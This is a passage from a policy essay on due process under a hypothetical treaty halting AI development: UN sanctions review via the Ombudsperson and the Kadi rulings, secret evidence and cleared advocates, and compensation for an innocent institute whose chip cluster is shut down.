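After the first judgment, European governments risked having to choose between UN sanctions and EU law. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review people's requests to be removed from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only inform the committee's decision. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. This is a form of reverse consensus, like the one that protects rulings in trade disputes. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him, following the Ombudsperson's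 review of his case.

The European court could not give orders to the Security Council, but the sanctions would have been much weaker without European banks, so the Council had a practical reason to let somebody else examine the evidence. The separation is only partial, because the committee still decides whom to list and a permanent member can veto a removal that reaches the Council.

According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the committee had decided 102 requests through this process by September 2024, granting 71 and refusing 31. Figures from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) imply that 57 of the first 73 requests succeeded (78 per cent), but only 14 of the next 29 did (48 per cent). The success rate may have fallen because the people with the strongest cases applied first. A successful request doesn't prove that the original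 listing was wrong, because the Ombudsperson considers whether there is a good reason for the listing now, and some people may have left al-Qaida since they were listed.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson depends heavily on governments' cooperation. In the two cases it completed in the six months before the 2024 report, seven states never replied to its questions. It had 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information and otherwise had to negotiate access during a case. In 2021 it reported that one state had said it would stop the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so they spoke by video. The post was empty for about eleven months after August 2017, and the current mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

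Few people apply, and the Ombudsperson thinks one reason may be that many on the list don't know the office exists. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use it. Powerful people may not need the office. The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* records that the Security Council itself removed Syria's new president and interior minister from the list in 2025.

A halt treaty could create a stronger reviewer from the start, with a permanent mandate and a right to see the evidence. The reviewer would also have to work much faster, because an AI company cut off from chips would probably no longer exist after eleven years.

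### Evidence that the accused can't see

The service that reported the undeclared cluster wants to hide how it got the shipping records. Unless the judges know, they can't tell whether the records came from an honest engineer, a commercial rival or a forger. But if the source is an engineer and the host state finds out, the engineer may go to prison.

AI adds another reason for secrecy. Evidence from a forbidden project might include a method for training powerful models with much less computation, and disclosing the method would help others violate the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

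One solution is a security-cleared advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused. Britain has used such lawyers in deportation cases involving national security since the late 1990s. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the arrangement can be fair only if the accused knows enough about the allegations to give the lawyer useful instructions.

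In the cluster case, the tribunal could tell the medical institute when the suspicious shipments arrived and how many chips they contained, without revealing who supplied the records. The institute could then look for its invoices. It would be harder to find an advocate whom both sides trust. The United States won't show its intelligence to a lawyer whom China chose, and China has little reason to trust one with an American security clearance. They might accept an advocate from a third country whom they had both approved before any dispute began.

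In a sealed review, only the judges and the side with the secrets see the evidence. This is quick, but judges may miss errors that an opponent would have caught. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A secret court had approved all four applications after hearing only from the government.

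The second Kadi judgment offers a useful rule for sealed evidence. The judges first decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, they must ignore it. If the secrecy is justified, they decide how much less weight to give the evidence because the accused could not answer it. This rule would give a government a reason to disclose more if it wanted its evidence to count fully.

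Publishing the evidence later lets outsiders judge the officials, though it doesn't help an institute whose chips are off today. The length of the delay should depend on what the evidence would reveal. A satellite's abilities may stop being sensitive after several years, but an engineer could need protection for life, and a training method might be dangerous until the halt ends. The inspectorate should give the tribunal its complete file on the day it acts, so that nobody can make the evidence look stronger before it is published.

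Sealed review seems good enough for a two-week shutdown. Before the enforcers permanently remove the chips, the institute should have an advocate and a summary of the case against it. If a government bombs the building instead, it may not show anyone its evidence until afterwards.

### When the cluster is innocent

Suppose the inspectors find only medical research. A two-week shutdown of 2,000 H100s wastes 672,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, that is about $1.3 million, or roughly 2 per cent of what the chips cost. If 49 of every 50 shutdowns hit an innocent institute of this size, compensating them all would cost $66 million for each real violation. That is about the price of one such cluster, so the parties to a treaty could afford generous compensation.

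The money should come from a common fund. If the inspectorate paid out of its own budget, it could save money by ignoring doubtful reports, since it wouldn't have to pay for violations it missed. The fund could include deposits forfeited by accusers who acted in bad faith. The institute's award might be reduced because its chips were undeclared. But if the institute had declared them to its own government, which never passed the declaration on, the host state should pay.

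International organisations don't reliably compensate the people they harm. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed around 10,000 people. American courts dismissed a lawsuit by victims because the UN has legal immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and announced a $400 million plan for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money. A halt treaty would need to waive immunity for compensation claims and require governments to pay into a compensation fund in advance.

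Courts can also demand strict proof of losses. The EU wrongly put an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, under its nuclear sanctions in 2011. The company asked for millions of euros but couldn't prove its financial losses to the court. It received €50,000 for damage to its reputation. Fixed payments for each day of a shutdown would spare an honest institute most of the dispute over how much it lost.

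Whether victims of an attack are compensated depends a good deal on who they are. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Sudan. The US government said the factory was linked to nerve gas and to Osama bin Laden, and cited a soil sample the CIA had secretly obtained. Outside experts questioned the evidence. The owner sued for compensation and lost. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed another case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political question.

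In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States had a much stronger reason to repair relations with China than with Sudan. If the United States bombed the medical institute under the draft treaty's rules, the institute's chances of compensation would probably depend on how much it needed the host state.

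If the chips were only switched off, the treaty's members could dismiss a director who had ignored warnings, and the inspectorate could discipline the manager who removed the analyst's doubt. Neither should lose their job just because the institute turned out to be innocent, since officials who feared dismissal after every false alarm would stop ordering shutdowns.

A review could clear the institute's name and publish as much of the evidence as is safe. It couldn't protect an engineer whom the host state had already identified by the timing of the complaint, or give patients back the time they lost. It could also find out whether other reports had left out doubts, and make one named official responsible for ensuring that the tribunal sees such doubts in future cases.
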